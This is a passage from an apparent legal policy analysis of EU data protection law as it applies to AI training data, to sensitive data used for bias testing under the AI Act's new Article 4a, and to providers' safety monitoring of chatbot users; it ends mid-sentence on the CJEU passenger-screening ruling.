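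Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia had a different objection, that the GDPR should not contain rules for one particular technology. Lokke Moerel, a privacy lawyer, criticised the Commission's version on practical grounds. In White's summary, she thought it would "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify". The argument for the article is legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts it among the proposal's gains because uncertainty over the legal ground has held back AI development in Europe. The Cologne dispute suggests that certainty about the ground is only a modest gain, because the parties there argued mostly about necessity, balancing and sensitive data, and Article 88bis settles only the last of these.

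#### Germany's vote and the next steps

Reports conflict on how Germany voted. According to noyb, the Council adopted the position "with the support of Germany". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Cornelißen repeats this. Rudl's account is more credible because it names the three states and, citing government sources, gives some of Germany's reasons, namely the missing impact assessment and the rules on cookie banners. Cornelißen adds that Germany found the protection of trade secrets too weak. None of these objections concerns AI training, so Germany may have supported the AI article and still rejected the package. Its vote is also no sign that it wanted stricter data protection. Weeks earlier, according to Ströbele Romero, Germany had held up the vote to propose exempting certain companies, non-profit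 organisations and individuals from the GDPR.

The Council, the Commission and the European Parliament can't start negotiating until Parliament adopts its position in February 2027. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree strongly. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants "a real deregulation agenda". They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

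### The assessment for one corpus

Suppose the developer in the EDPB's example has four billion posts from the last 20 years (the figures are invented). It wants to sell an assistant that answers everyday questions in informal language. Before training, it sets a list of tests and the score it needs on each. It then trains a small model several times, leaving out a different part of the corpus each time.

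| Part of the corpus | Posts | Loss of quality without it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open pages, last 10 years | 2 billion | Clear | Passes necessity, and balancing with safeguards |
| Open pages, older | 1.2 billion | None measurable | Fails necessity |
| Sites that bar crawlers | 0.4 billion | Small | Fails balancing |
| Pages behind a login | 0.3 billion | Clear | Fails balancing |
| Patient forums | 0.1 billion | Clear, on medical questions | Fails on sensitive data |

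The older posts fail most clearly. They add nothing that the developer can measure, and the people who wrote them had the least reason to expect this use. If they help in a smaller language, the developer can keep them for that language only. The posts behind a login are useful, but people wrote them for other members. Because the patient forums would improve the model's medical answers, the developer can't call the sensitive data in them incidental.

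Two billion posts remain. The developer publishes its list of sites, lets people opt out without giving a reason, waits three months before training on the posts, removes duplicates and tests the model for memorised passages. These measures give it a respectable case on necessity and balancing.

The developer then checks a random sample of 10,000 filtered posts by hand and finds 30 that mention somebody else's illness, religion or politics, which suggests there are about six million in the whole set. It can delete the 30, but its filter has missed the others. The entire remaining corpus is unlawful on a literal reading of the *Meta* judgment, but on the Cologne court's reading it is lawful until the people concerned complain. Which reading is right depends on whether the CJEU extends its reasoning on search engines to training data, or on whether lawmakers adopt the Council's exception first.

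## Sensitive data for finding and correcting bias

A company that wants to know whether its AI system discriminates usually has to collect sensitive data on purpose, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model tries to keep such data out of its training set. If a recruitment system wrongly rejects people from one ethnic group more often than others, nobody can detect this without knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits recording.

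Leaving ethnicity out of the system does not prevent the problem, because other data can stand in for it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, by the Dutch legal scholar Marvin van Bekkum (2024), gives an example that draws on an audit of the Dutch education agency. Students who live with their parents get a smaller grant, so some register a false address. In the example, the agency looks for fraud with a system that uses type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. These factors don't include ethnicity, but together they may predict it. To find out, the agency would have to try to predict students' ethnicity from the three factors, which requires knowing the ethnicity of some students (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*). The auditors in the real case had no such data and tested for bias against other groups,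 which gives a first impression at best.

### What the GDPR allowed before the AI Act

EU anti-discrimination directives protect six characteristics: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not sensitive data, so a company can record them for a bias test if it has an ordinary ground under Article 6, as Ruohonen (2024) explains in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*. The other four are sensitive (a disability usually counts as health data), so recording them also requires an exception under Article 9(2).

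None of the exceptions fitted well. Job applicants can hardly give valid consent, because they may fear that refusing will cost them the job. The exception for legal claims covers actual disputes, not precautionary checks. The exceptions for employment law, substantial public interest and research generally depend on a specific EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no EU country that had passed one for testing AI. British law has contained such a provision since 2018. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) also found no EU-level exemption for detecting bias.

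Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius examined in 2023 whether the EU should create an exception to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data, so that organisations could test AI systems for discrimination. The main argument in favour was that companies could check their own systems, and that equality bodies and researchers could check them too if companies shared the data.

The arguments against were also serious. In slides that the CNIL (2023) published, van Bekkum listed data breaches, unforeseen new uses, and the "chilling effect" of knowing that an organisation keeps such records. The Dutch population register is a grave precedent for new uses. It recorded people's religion, and the German occupiers used it during the Second World War to find Jewish residents. A company might also use bias testing as a pretext for collecting sensitive data. Van Bekkum also noted the view that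 the world was "not ready" because methods for testing and correcting AI systems were immature.

That last argument is the weakest, at least for detecting bias, since counting wrong rejections per group requires no advanced technique. The danger of new uses is harder to answer because even if the company that collects the data is honest, a later owner, a hacker or a government could misuse it. The EU responded by allowing the collection under certain conditions.

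### The word "strictly"

The exception in Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act served as the law that the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest requires. Two years later, the AI Omnibus moved the Article 10(5) exception to a new Article 4a. The word "strictly" was removed and then restored during the legislative process.

| Text | Test | Who could use sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft AI Act, 2021 | "Strictly necessary" | Providers of high-risk systems |
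| Article 10(5) of the AI Act, 2024 | "Strictly necessary", with six conditions | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | "Necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
| Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026 | "Strictly necessary" for everyone, with the same six conditions | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, within limits |

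A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education, credit and policing, and those that serve as safety components of certain regulated products.

Article 10(5) never applied, because the AI Omnibus deleted it six days before Article 10 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

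The Commission presented its 2025 proposal as a way to make it easier to comply with data protection law. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported extending the exception to more organisations. They reasoned that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that an undetected bias may harm more people than the test that would reveal it. But they asked lawmakers to restore the strict necessity requirement for everyone, to limit the exception to sufficiently serious risks when systems fall outside the high-risk category, and to give examples. They also found it unclear whether the draft required organisations to look for bias or only allowed them to.

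Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to reinstate strict necessity. The final text also makes clear that the extension creates no duty. Recital 9 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the example of biased tools for scoring permit or licence applications, which can keep some groups from using public services.

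Restoring the word "strictly" matters, even though the courts have used "strictly necessary" loosely. The CJEU gave weight to the added word in the Bulgarian police case, and a court using the same method would have read its removal as a deliberate relaxation of the test. Companies would have cited the deletion in disputes, and they lose that argument now that the word is restored.

### Who may use the exception, and for which biases

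Under Article 4a(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to carry out the bias checks that Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires for training, validation and testing datasets. These checks become compulsory on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Recital 9, providers may rely on this exception earlier to prepare.

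Paragraph 2 covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other systems and models. They may use sensitive data only to find and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

This threshold excludes some biases. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* argued that lawmakers did not want the earlier version to cover every possible bias. Its example was trade union membership, which the EU's anti-discrimination directives do not mention, although Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France protect it in their own laws. But the threshold depends on the kind of harm, not its size. "Negative impact on fundamental rights" has no adjective such as "serious", so the EDPB and the EDPS got only part of what they wanted.

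The extension helps with a case that van Bekkum used to show the limits of Article 10(5). The Dutch dating app Breeze recommended people based on likes from similar users, which disadvantaged users of some ethnicities. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the company was both allowed and required to correct this. Article 10(5) would not have helped Breeze, because dating apps are not high-risk. The bias may also have come from the users or the algorithm, while Article 10(5) covered only biases in datasets. Article 4a(2) has neither restriction.

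Oddly, this may leave the provider of a high-risk system with less freedom than its customers. Read literally, the wording allows an employer to use sensitive data to test how a recruitment system treats real applicants, but allows the company that built the system to use such data only to examine its datasets.

#### Permission without a duty

Paragraph 2 ends by stating that it "does not create any obligation" to detect and correct bias, so an employer can decide not to test. But the employer remains liable under anti-discrimination law if its system puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if it did not know.

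The sentence also affects the choice of legal ground, because an organisation that uses Article 4a still needs one from Article 6 of the GDPR. Van Bekkum thought the most plausible ground for providers of high-risk systems was the legal obligation to check for bias. Paragraph 2 imposes no such obligation, so a private deployer will normally have to rely on legitimate interest, pass the balancing test and let people object. If many people object, the remaining sample may no longer represent the group, and the bias test loses its value.

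### The six conditions

Anyone relying on Article 4a must meet all six of its conditions. The table shows how they apply to the recruitment firm with 20,000 past applications, which built its own screening system.

| Condition | What the recruitment firm would do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Try the alternatives and keep the results |
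| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Store ethnic origin under code numbers in a system that only produces group totals |
| (c) Strict and documented access controls, with confidentiality duties | Let two named analysts run the test and log each query |
| (d) No transmission to other parties, and no access by them | Keep the ethnicity column away from clients and outside researchers |
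| (e) Deletion once the bias is gone or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Fix a deletion date before collecting anything |
| (f) A record of why sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data would not do | Write down the reasons, with the test results behind them |

Condition (a) is stricter than the ordinary necessity test. It rules out using sensitive data if an alternative does the job "effectively", even if the alternative works less well. The strict test in *Schecke* worked the same way. If a milder method reveals the bias clearly enough to act on, the firm may not collect ethnicity data to measure the bias more exactly.

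Condition (d) causes the most practical trouble. Ruohonen gives the example of a European company that sends its data to overseas researchers who specialise in removing bias, which the condition forbids. Van Bekkum describes a Dutch employer that rents a recruitment system from a Greek provider. The employer knows who applies, while the provider knows how the system works. Article 4a now lets the employer run its own test, but the employer may not send the provider the labelled applications. It can send group totals if the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified.

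Many recruitment systems also contain a language model built by a third company. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the AI Act's requirements into a checklist of questions. They found that the company using such a system may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. A company in that position can't examine the model's training data, so it has to look for bias in the results, which requires knowing which groups the applicants belong to.

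### Alternatives to collecting ethnicity data

The recruitment firm must try other methods first, but there is little published evidence on how well they work. *Fairness versus Privacy*, a post from a research group at VU Amsterdam, describes privacy-protecting methods as understudied. A company therefore has to test them on its own system.

#### Guessing from names and postcodes

Suppose the screening system makes a wrong decision on 10% of applicants from the majority and 15% of those from a minority. The firm does not know anyone's ethnic origin, so it guesses from surnames and postcodes. Of the people it labels as minority, 70% really are. Of those it labels as majority, 5% belong to the minority. The firm then measures these error rates:

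- people labelled as minority: 0.70 × 15% + 0.30 × 10% = 13.5%
- people labelled as majority: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 15% = 10.25%

The firm measures a gap of 3.25 percentage points when the real gap is 5. This calculation assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to wrong decisions, which may be false. If the system reacts to surnames, it treats people with recognisable surnames worst, and the firm labels those people correctly. The measured gap could then be larger than the real one. Without some true labels, the firm cannot tell whether it is underestimating or overestimating the gap.

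Guessing people's ethnic origins does not avoid the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Under the CJEU's rulings on inferred and incorrect information, a list of such guesses is sensitive data even if some of them are wrong.

Official statistics on each postcode avoid labelling individuals, but they describe everyone who lives there, and van Bekkum notes about the student grants that the general population may differ from the people the system assesses. A national statistics office could do better where it already holds data on people's origins. The firm would send it the applicants' details and the system's decisions, and the office would return only totals for each group. The firm would never see anyone's origin, though it would need a legal ground for sending the details.

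#### Synthetic data

A program that generates realistic applicants needs a sample of real data to learn from, as it does for synthetic training data. Here the sample has to include ethnic origin, because the program cannot reproduce a link between ethnic origin and the system's errors if that link is missing from the sample. Van Bekkum therefore thinks that the provider may need the exception to process this data. The European Disability Forum (EDF) warns in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* that synthetic data may also carry over the gaps and wrong assumptions of the original data.

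Invented data work much better for the narrower question of whether the system reacts to names. The firm can write 1,000 CVs, make a copy of each with a name common in the minority, and compare the system's decisions, without using any real person's data. A difference between the pairs proves that there is a bias. If there is no difference, the system may still treat the groups unequally, because it may penalise something that is more common among real minority applicants, such as a foreign degree or a gap in employment.

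#### Voluntary surveys

The firm could ask people about their ethnic origin after it has filled the post. Their consent is more likely to be valid then, because refusing can no longer hurt their chances. But people whom the system wrongly rejected may be less likely to answer. Suppose 1,000 minority applicants include 150 whom the system wrongly rejected. If 40% of the others answer but only 20% of those 150, the firm hears from 340 people whom it treated correctly and 30 whom it did not. It measures an error rate of 8% instead of 15%. Since the majority's rate is 10%, it wrongly concludes that the system favours the minority.

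The firm can check for this because it knows which applicants it rejected. If rejected applicants answer less often than successful ones, it can give their answers more weight. That correction works only if the rejected applicants who answered resemble those who did not.

A survey still collects sensitive data, so it isn't "other data" under condition (a). A firm with valid explicit consent does not need Article 4a. But a firm that labels everyone without asking will find it hard to argue that its approach is strictly necessary, because the CJEU suggested in the Dutch tennis case that a controller could simply ask people, even under the ordinary necessity test.

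#### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography allows two organisations to calculate a total without either of them seeing the data behind it. In one simple method, an applicant's answer becomes 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else, and the applicant's browser splits that number into two random-looking parts that add up to it. The firm gets one part and an independent body, such as an equality authority, gets the other. For three wrongly rejected applicants, the parts might look like this:

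| Applicant | Answer | Firm's part | Independent body's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | −36 |
| B | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 85 | −84 |
| Total | 2 | 110 | −108 |

Each side adds up its own column and reveals only the total. The difference between the totals is the number of wrongly rejected minority applicants, 110 − 108 = 2. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that one part alone reveals nothing.

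This method is more accurate than guessing because its result is exact. But applicants still have to answer the question, so the result depends on who responds, as it does with the survey. Totals also reveal less about the cause of a bias than individual records do, which can make the bias harder for the firm to correct. No court has decided whether condition (d) allows the independent body to hold its part. The better reading is that it does, because the body cannot learn anything about anyone from it.

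On this comparison, the recruitment firm should start with pairs of invented CVs, which put nobody's privacy at risk. If these reveal a bias, the firm can correct it straight away. If they do not, it should try official totals where they exist, then a survey with encrypted answers. The firm has a good case for recording ethnic origin without consent only when these methods fail or produce too few answers.

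### How many people the test needs

Even then, the firm is not allowed to label all 20,000 applications just because it has them. Van Bekkum observes that a smaller sample will often be enough, and names power analysis as the technique for finding the smallest sufficient sample.

A power analysis starts from two risks. The usual convention is a 5% significance level, which means that if the groups do not differ, the test raises a false alarm in one case out of 20. The other convention is 80% power, which means that if the gap really is as large as the one the firm is looking for, the test will find it in four cases out of five. For error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

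n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the two conventions. The divisor is the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

| Error rate, majority | Error rate, minority | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,700 |

The amount of sensitive data that is strictly necessary depends on how large a gap the firm considers serious. To detect a gap of 5 points, it needs about 680 people per group, and labelling 3,800 would be excessive. If a gap of 2 points matters, 680 people are too few, and the test will probably miss the bias. Collecting sensitive data for that test is also hard to justify, because data that cannot serve the purpose are not necessary for it.

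The formula assumes groups of equal size, which are rare in practice. If one applicant in ten belongs to the minority, the firm would need to label about 4,300 randomly chosen applications, roughly 430 from the minority and 3,900 from the majority. The larger majority sample partly makes up for the smaller minority one. To detect a gap of 2 points, the firm would need about 22,700 applications, more than it has.

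If the firm guesses ethnic origin from names and postcodes, the gap it can measure shrinks from 5 points to 3.25, and it needs about 1,550 people per group instead of 680. It would have to make sensitive guesses about more than twice as many people, and the result would be less reliable.

Comparing several groups also raises the number of people needed. Ruohonen criticises fairness research for often considering just two groups, although discrimination may involve several characteristics at once. With ten separate comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 40%. The simplest remedy is a stricter significance level of 0.5% for each comparison, which increases the number of people needed from 680 to about 1,160.

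#### Who decides which gap is serious

The law does not specify how large a gap has to be to matter. The AI Act does not define bias, and van Bekkum notes that the link between a measured bias and unlawful discrimination is often unclear. The firm therefore has to choose a threshold, and it can abuse that choice. It can declare a gap of 1 point intolerable to justify labelling every applicant it has ever had, or decide that only a gap of 10 points matters, run a small test, find nothing and call the system fair.

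The best protection is to set the gap before collecting any data and, as with a target error rate, to base it on what a mistake does to people. The number of people affected also matters. If 100,000 minority applicants go through a system each year, a gap of 2 percentage points means 2,000 additional wrong decisions a year. This reasoning belongs in the record that condition (f) requires, where a regulator can check the arithmetic.

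Power analysis estimates only how much data the firm needs to detect a bias, and correcting the bias can take more labelled data, for example if the firm retrains the system with greater weight on the minority's applications. In that case, the firm can collect labels in batches and stop once the gap no longer narrows, as in the recommendation experiments.

### Objections from civil society

EDF does not dispute that AI systems discriminate against people with disabilities or that someone must correct this. It objects that Article 4a lets organisations use data about a person's disability without consent and judge for themselves whether they need the data, how much they may use and whether they have kept to the limits. It adds that such data, for instance recordings of sign language or atypical speech, can be valuable, and fears that companies will use it to improve their products without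 paying anyone.

According to EDF, networks of European equality bodies and human rights institutions have warned that large-scale collection of sensitive data could become normal. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts wanted the law to exclude children's data from Article 4a, but the final text does not exclude it.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, also argues that pseudonymisation is a weak safeguard for detailed records, since advanced AI tools can identify the people in them. It adds that authorities will find it harder to notice misuse of sensitive data in systems outside the high-risk category, because most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to those systems.

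The gap in oversight is smaller than this suggests. The EDPB and the EDPS stress that data protection authorities supervise any use of Article 4a, whatever the risk category, and these authorities have the GDPR's full powers. But they have no routine way of learning about such use. A company does not have to tell anyone that it has started a bias test, so an authority will usually hear of one only through a complaint or a data breach. A duty to notify the authority would have been a small burden on companies.

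The objection about self-assessment applies to almost every rule in the GDPR, because the controller always makes the first judgement. It is stronger here because people often won't know that a company has recorded or guessed their ethnic origin, and so won't complain. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a fairness research paper, similarly warns that leaving the interpretation to providers invites inconsistent application at the expense of data protection.

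Other fairness researchers value the exception. *It's complicated* (2025) treats it as an example of how the AI Act gives providers rights as well as burdens, which the Act's critics often overlook. Without the exception, a company that suspects its system of discriminating would have to break data protection law to find out whether it is breaking anti-discrimination law.

### Deletion and later monitoring

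Condition (e) protects people by making companies delete the data once they have corrected the bias. But many companies keep retraining their models after launch, as Ruohonen notes, and a new version can bring back an old bias after the labelled data are gone. In van Bekkum's reading, EU lawmakers deliberately included detecting and correcting bias but left out monitoring, so that providers could not process sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life.

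Deleting its test data could lead the recruitment firm to collect more data in total. If it retrains its system every year and tests each version on 4,300 newly labelled applications, it will have labelled applications from 21,500 people after five years. If it kept and reused the first set, it would need only 4,300.

That comparison makes deletion look worse than it is, because an old sample goes out of date. Applicants, jobs and the labour market change, so a system that treats applicants fairly in 2026 may not do so in 2031. A firm needs new data anyway to know how its system treats current applicants. Stored data are useful mainly for checking whether a new version of the system is worse than the last one, since a direct comparison requires testing both versions on the same applications.

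The firm can do much of this lawfully. It can keep the group totals from each test, because these are anonymous if the groups are large enough. It can keep the invented CVs indefinitely and use them to test every new version. For a fixed set of real applications, it can recruit paid volunteers who give explicit consent, which takes the data outside Article 4a and its deletion rule. However, volunteers may withdraw and may differ from ordinary applicants.

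The wording also leaves some room for interpretation. A firm cannot know that it has corrected a bias until it has tested the corrected system, so it may reasonably keep the data until that test is over. If the first test finds no bias, only the retention period determines when the firm must delete the data. A retention period that runs until the system is retired would defeat the purpose of the deletion condition. A period that lasts until the next planned version is tested, a few months later, is easier to defend if the firm can show that collecting a new sample would intrude on more people.

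## Monitoring of AI users for safety

Safety monitoring continues for as long as the service runs, whereas training runs and bias tests end. It covers every user, although nearly all have done nothing wrong, and it includes conversations about illnesses, debts and fears that people may have told nobody else about.

### What providers collect

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence with ChatGPT:

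1. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.
2. Trained staff assess whatever these systems flag, reading the surrounding conversation and looking at earlier behaviour.
3. The staff dismiss the case, close the account or pass it on for a deeper investigation.
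4. If conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

Users can appeal against a ban. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert about signs of acute distress, but they cannot read the conversations.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown by outcome or place, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company plans to publish its first report on this work in early 2027. It also intends to let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

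OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child abuse between January and June 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. In the same months, governments made 146 requests for user content, 620 for other user data and 28 in emergencies. Under its policy for these requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses data only in response to valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

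OpenAI also estimates the ages of ChatGPT users. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically gives a restricted version to anyone who seems to be under 18 or who gives an age between 13 and 17. Adults whom the system misjudges can prove their age through an outside firm, Persona. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has not published how many adults this affects. Estimating ages spares most people an identity check, but it requires analysing everyone's behaviour, and adults it misjudges must hand over more data or accept the restrictions. A proof of age that reveals only whether the holder is over 18 would be a less intrusive way to correct mistakes.

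Providers keep the data for widely varying periods. In 2025 OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs from its developer interface for up to 30 days. Anthropic's policy that year was to keep conversations flagged by its classifiers for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the provider keeps nothing after answering. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the exception is images flagged as possible child abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for review and reporting.

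### Four purposes

"Safety", like "improving our services", is too broad a purpose to assess for necessity, because it covers at least four aims that each need different data.

| Purpose | Data that serve it | Alternative the provider has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping misuse | The flagged conversation and the account identifier | Refusing the request and storing nothing |
| Protecting users at risk | The current conversation | Showing a crisis line in the chat, without a record or a human reader |
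| Investigating an incident | Conversations connected with the incident | Preserving those conversations once the incident is known |
| Training safety classifiers | Examples of harmful and harmless requests | Invented examples, or conversations from users who agree |

Stopping misuse is the clearest reason to store user data. A refusal deals with a single request, but to close the account of someone who repeatedly makes prohibited requests, the provider needs to know that they came from the same account. Recital 49 of the GDPR supports storing data for this purpose when the misuse is an attack on the provider's own systems. For other misuse, the provider needs to do a full legitimate interest assessment.

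Protecting users at risk is the hardest kind of safety monitoring to justify legally. A message about suicidal thoughts is health data, so the provider needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to process it. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and someone typing to a chatbot can usually consent. A provider can avoid most of the problem by responding within the chat and keeping no record. If it wants to alert somebody else, it can ask the user for consent beforehand. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature of this kind, which lets adults name a trusted contact to be notified if the user seems to need support. A user who sets this up is in a good position to consent to it.

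For investigations, the provider can keep a short rolling log and preserve only the relevant part when an incident occurs. This approach, known as "quick freeze" in the debate over phone records, has the same weakness here. A log of the last 30 days would cover incidents that come to light quickly, but not a crime that the police connect to a chatbot a year later.

If a provider stores conversations to catch misuse and later trains classifiers on them, it is using the data for a new purpose. It therefore needs to check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one and compare the alternatives again.

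### What the AI Act requires providers to record

The AI Act gives providers reasons to monitor, but does not require them to store everyone's conversations. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. They must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if the system may have caused a death.

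These duties apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Under the amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which leaves companies three months to use them. A log of events need not contain everything a person submitted. For the recruitment firm's screening system, an investigator could reconstruct a decision from the time, the system version, the score and a reference to the application, without a second copy of the CV.

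An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, but the model behind it may be subject to other rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing a systemic risk, must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The code of practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It also calls for monitoring after release and suggests methods such as user feedback, channels for reporting problems, and logging that preserves privacy.

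The AI Act's safety monitoring duties do not exempt a provider from the GDPR. Article 2(7) leaves data protection law and the confidentiality of communications intact, with two exceptions that do not cover safety monitoring. A provider can therefore rely on a legal obligation only for the data that the obligation requires. Much of what it needs to know about incidents will come from complaints, journalists and the police.

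The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires hosting services to promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Even if it does, the duty covers only what the company has noticed, and the Act forbids states from imposing a general obligation to monitor.

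### The new prohibitions and recital 12

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also prohibited certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers providers whose systems are intended to produce such material. It also covers providers whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly produce it without significant modification, if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct observed or reported misuse. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so companies worried about being fined may record too much user data.

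Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, lists possible safeguards, including "abuse detection mechanisms", cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and acting on complaints. For providers that keep control of their system, for example by offering it through a website, the recital adds methods for tracking and reporting misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law".

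The word "could" makes the listed measures optional. To keep an image generator from producing a forbidden picture, the provider can check each picture before showing it and delete the ones that fail, without recording who asked. An account identifier becomes useful when the provider wants to stop a person who tries repeatedly. A log of conversations about other subjects serves neither aim.

Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers therefore need evidence that their safeguards work. Much of it can come from counts of blocked outputs and tests by their own staff, and the AI Omnibus allows legitimate testing of this kind. The standard also rises as tools improve. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool on 16 November 2026, and a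 provider that stored more conversations while ignoring better filters would have the wrong priorities.

### The temporary permission to scan messages

The EU regulates voluntary monitoring most extensively in its rules on private messages. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications, and since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps. Companies that searched messages on these services for child abuse material therefore needed an exemption, which a temporary regulation gave them in 2021.

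In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the ePrivacy exemption to April 2028. The Parliament wanted a shorter extension, until August 2027, and a narrower scope. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that after negotiations with the member states failed, members rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. The exemption expired after 3 April 2026. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. They had no EU exemption until the summer. CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the member states gave final approval on 23 July to a new regulation, which runs until 3 April 2028.

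The conditions in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amount to a strict necessity test written out for companies:

- Providers may process only what is "strictly necessary" to find, remove and report child sexual abuse.
- The technology must be the least intrusive available. Tools that scan text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to deduce what the messages are about.
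- The provider must carry out an impact assessment and consult the data protection authority first, with a transition period for tools already in use.
- A person must confirm new material and suspected grooming (adults approaching children for sexual abuse) before the provider reports them.
- Providers must delete data at once if they find nothing, and within 12 months of the detection if they do.
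- They must publish their error rates every year.

The regulation does not apply to audio or to end-to-end encrypted messages. It lifts the confidentiality rule but provides no legal ground under the GDPR, so the company still has to satisfy Article 6 and, for sensitive data, Article 9.

A chatbot provider probably does not need this permission for ordinary conversations, because the user is writing to the provider's own system rather than to another person. That reasoning would not apply to group chats between people. The conditions are still a good template for any provider, since they show what EU lawmakers accept when a company searches private text for one of the gravest crimes. A provider that searches for something less serious would struggle to justify looser limits.

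Permanent rules have been under negotiation since 2022. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that a sixth round of talks at the end of September brought no agreement on scanning private chats. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes the positions in late November. Negotiators have provisionally left out encrypted content. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to allow only searches for known images that target specific users and are approved in advance. The next round is due on 8 December.

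The dispute over known and new material is partly about errors. Hash matching checks whether a file is one that experts have already identified, so it rarely flags the wrong person and reveals little about other people's pictures. Recognising a new image, a grooming conversation or a user who is planning an attack requires a guess.

### Screening air passengers

The CJEU dealt with guesses of this kind in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under a 2016 directive, airlines give the authorities the booking data of everyone flying into or out of the EU. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria that are supposed to indicate terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the national law that put this into effect. The Court upheld the directive, but only by reading strict limits into it:

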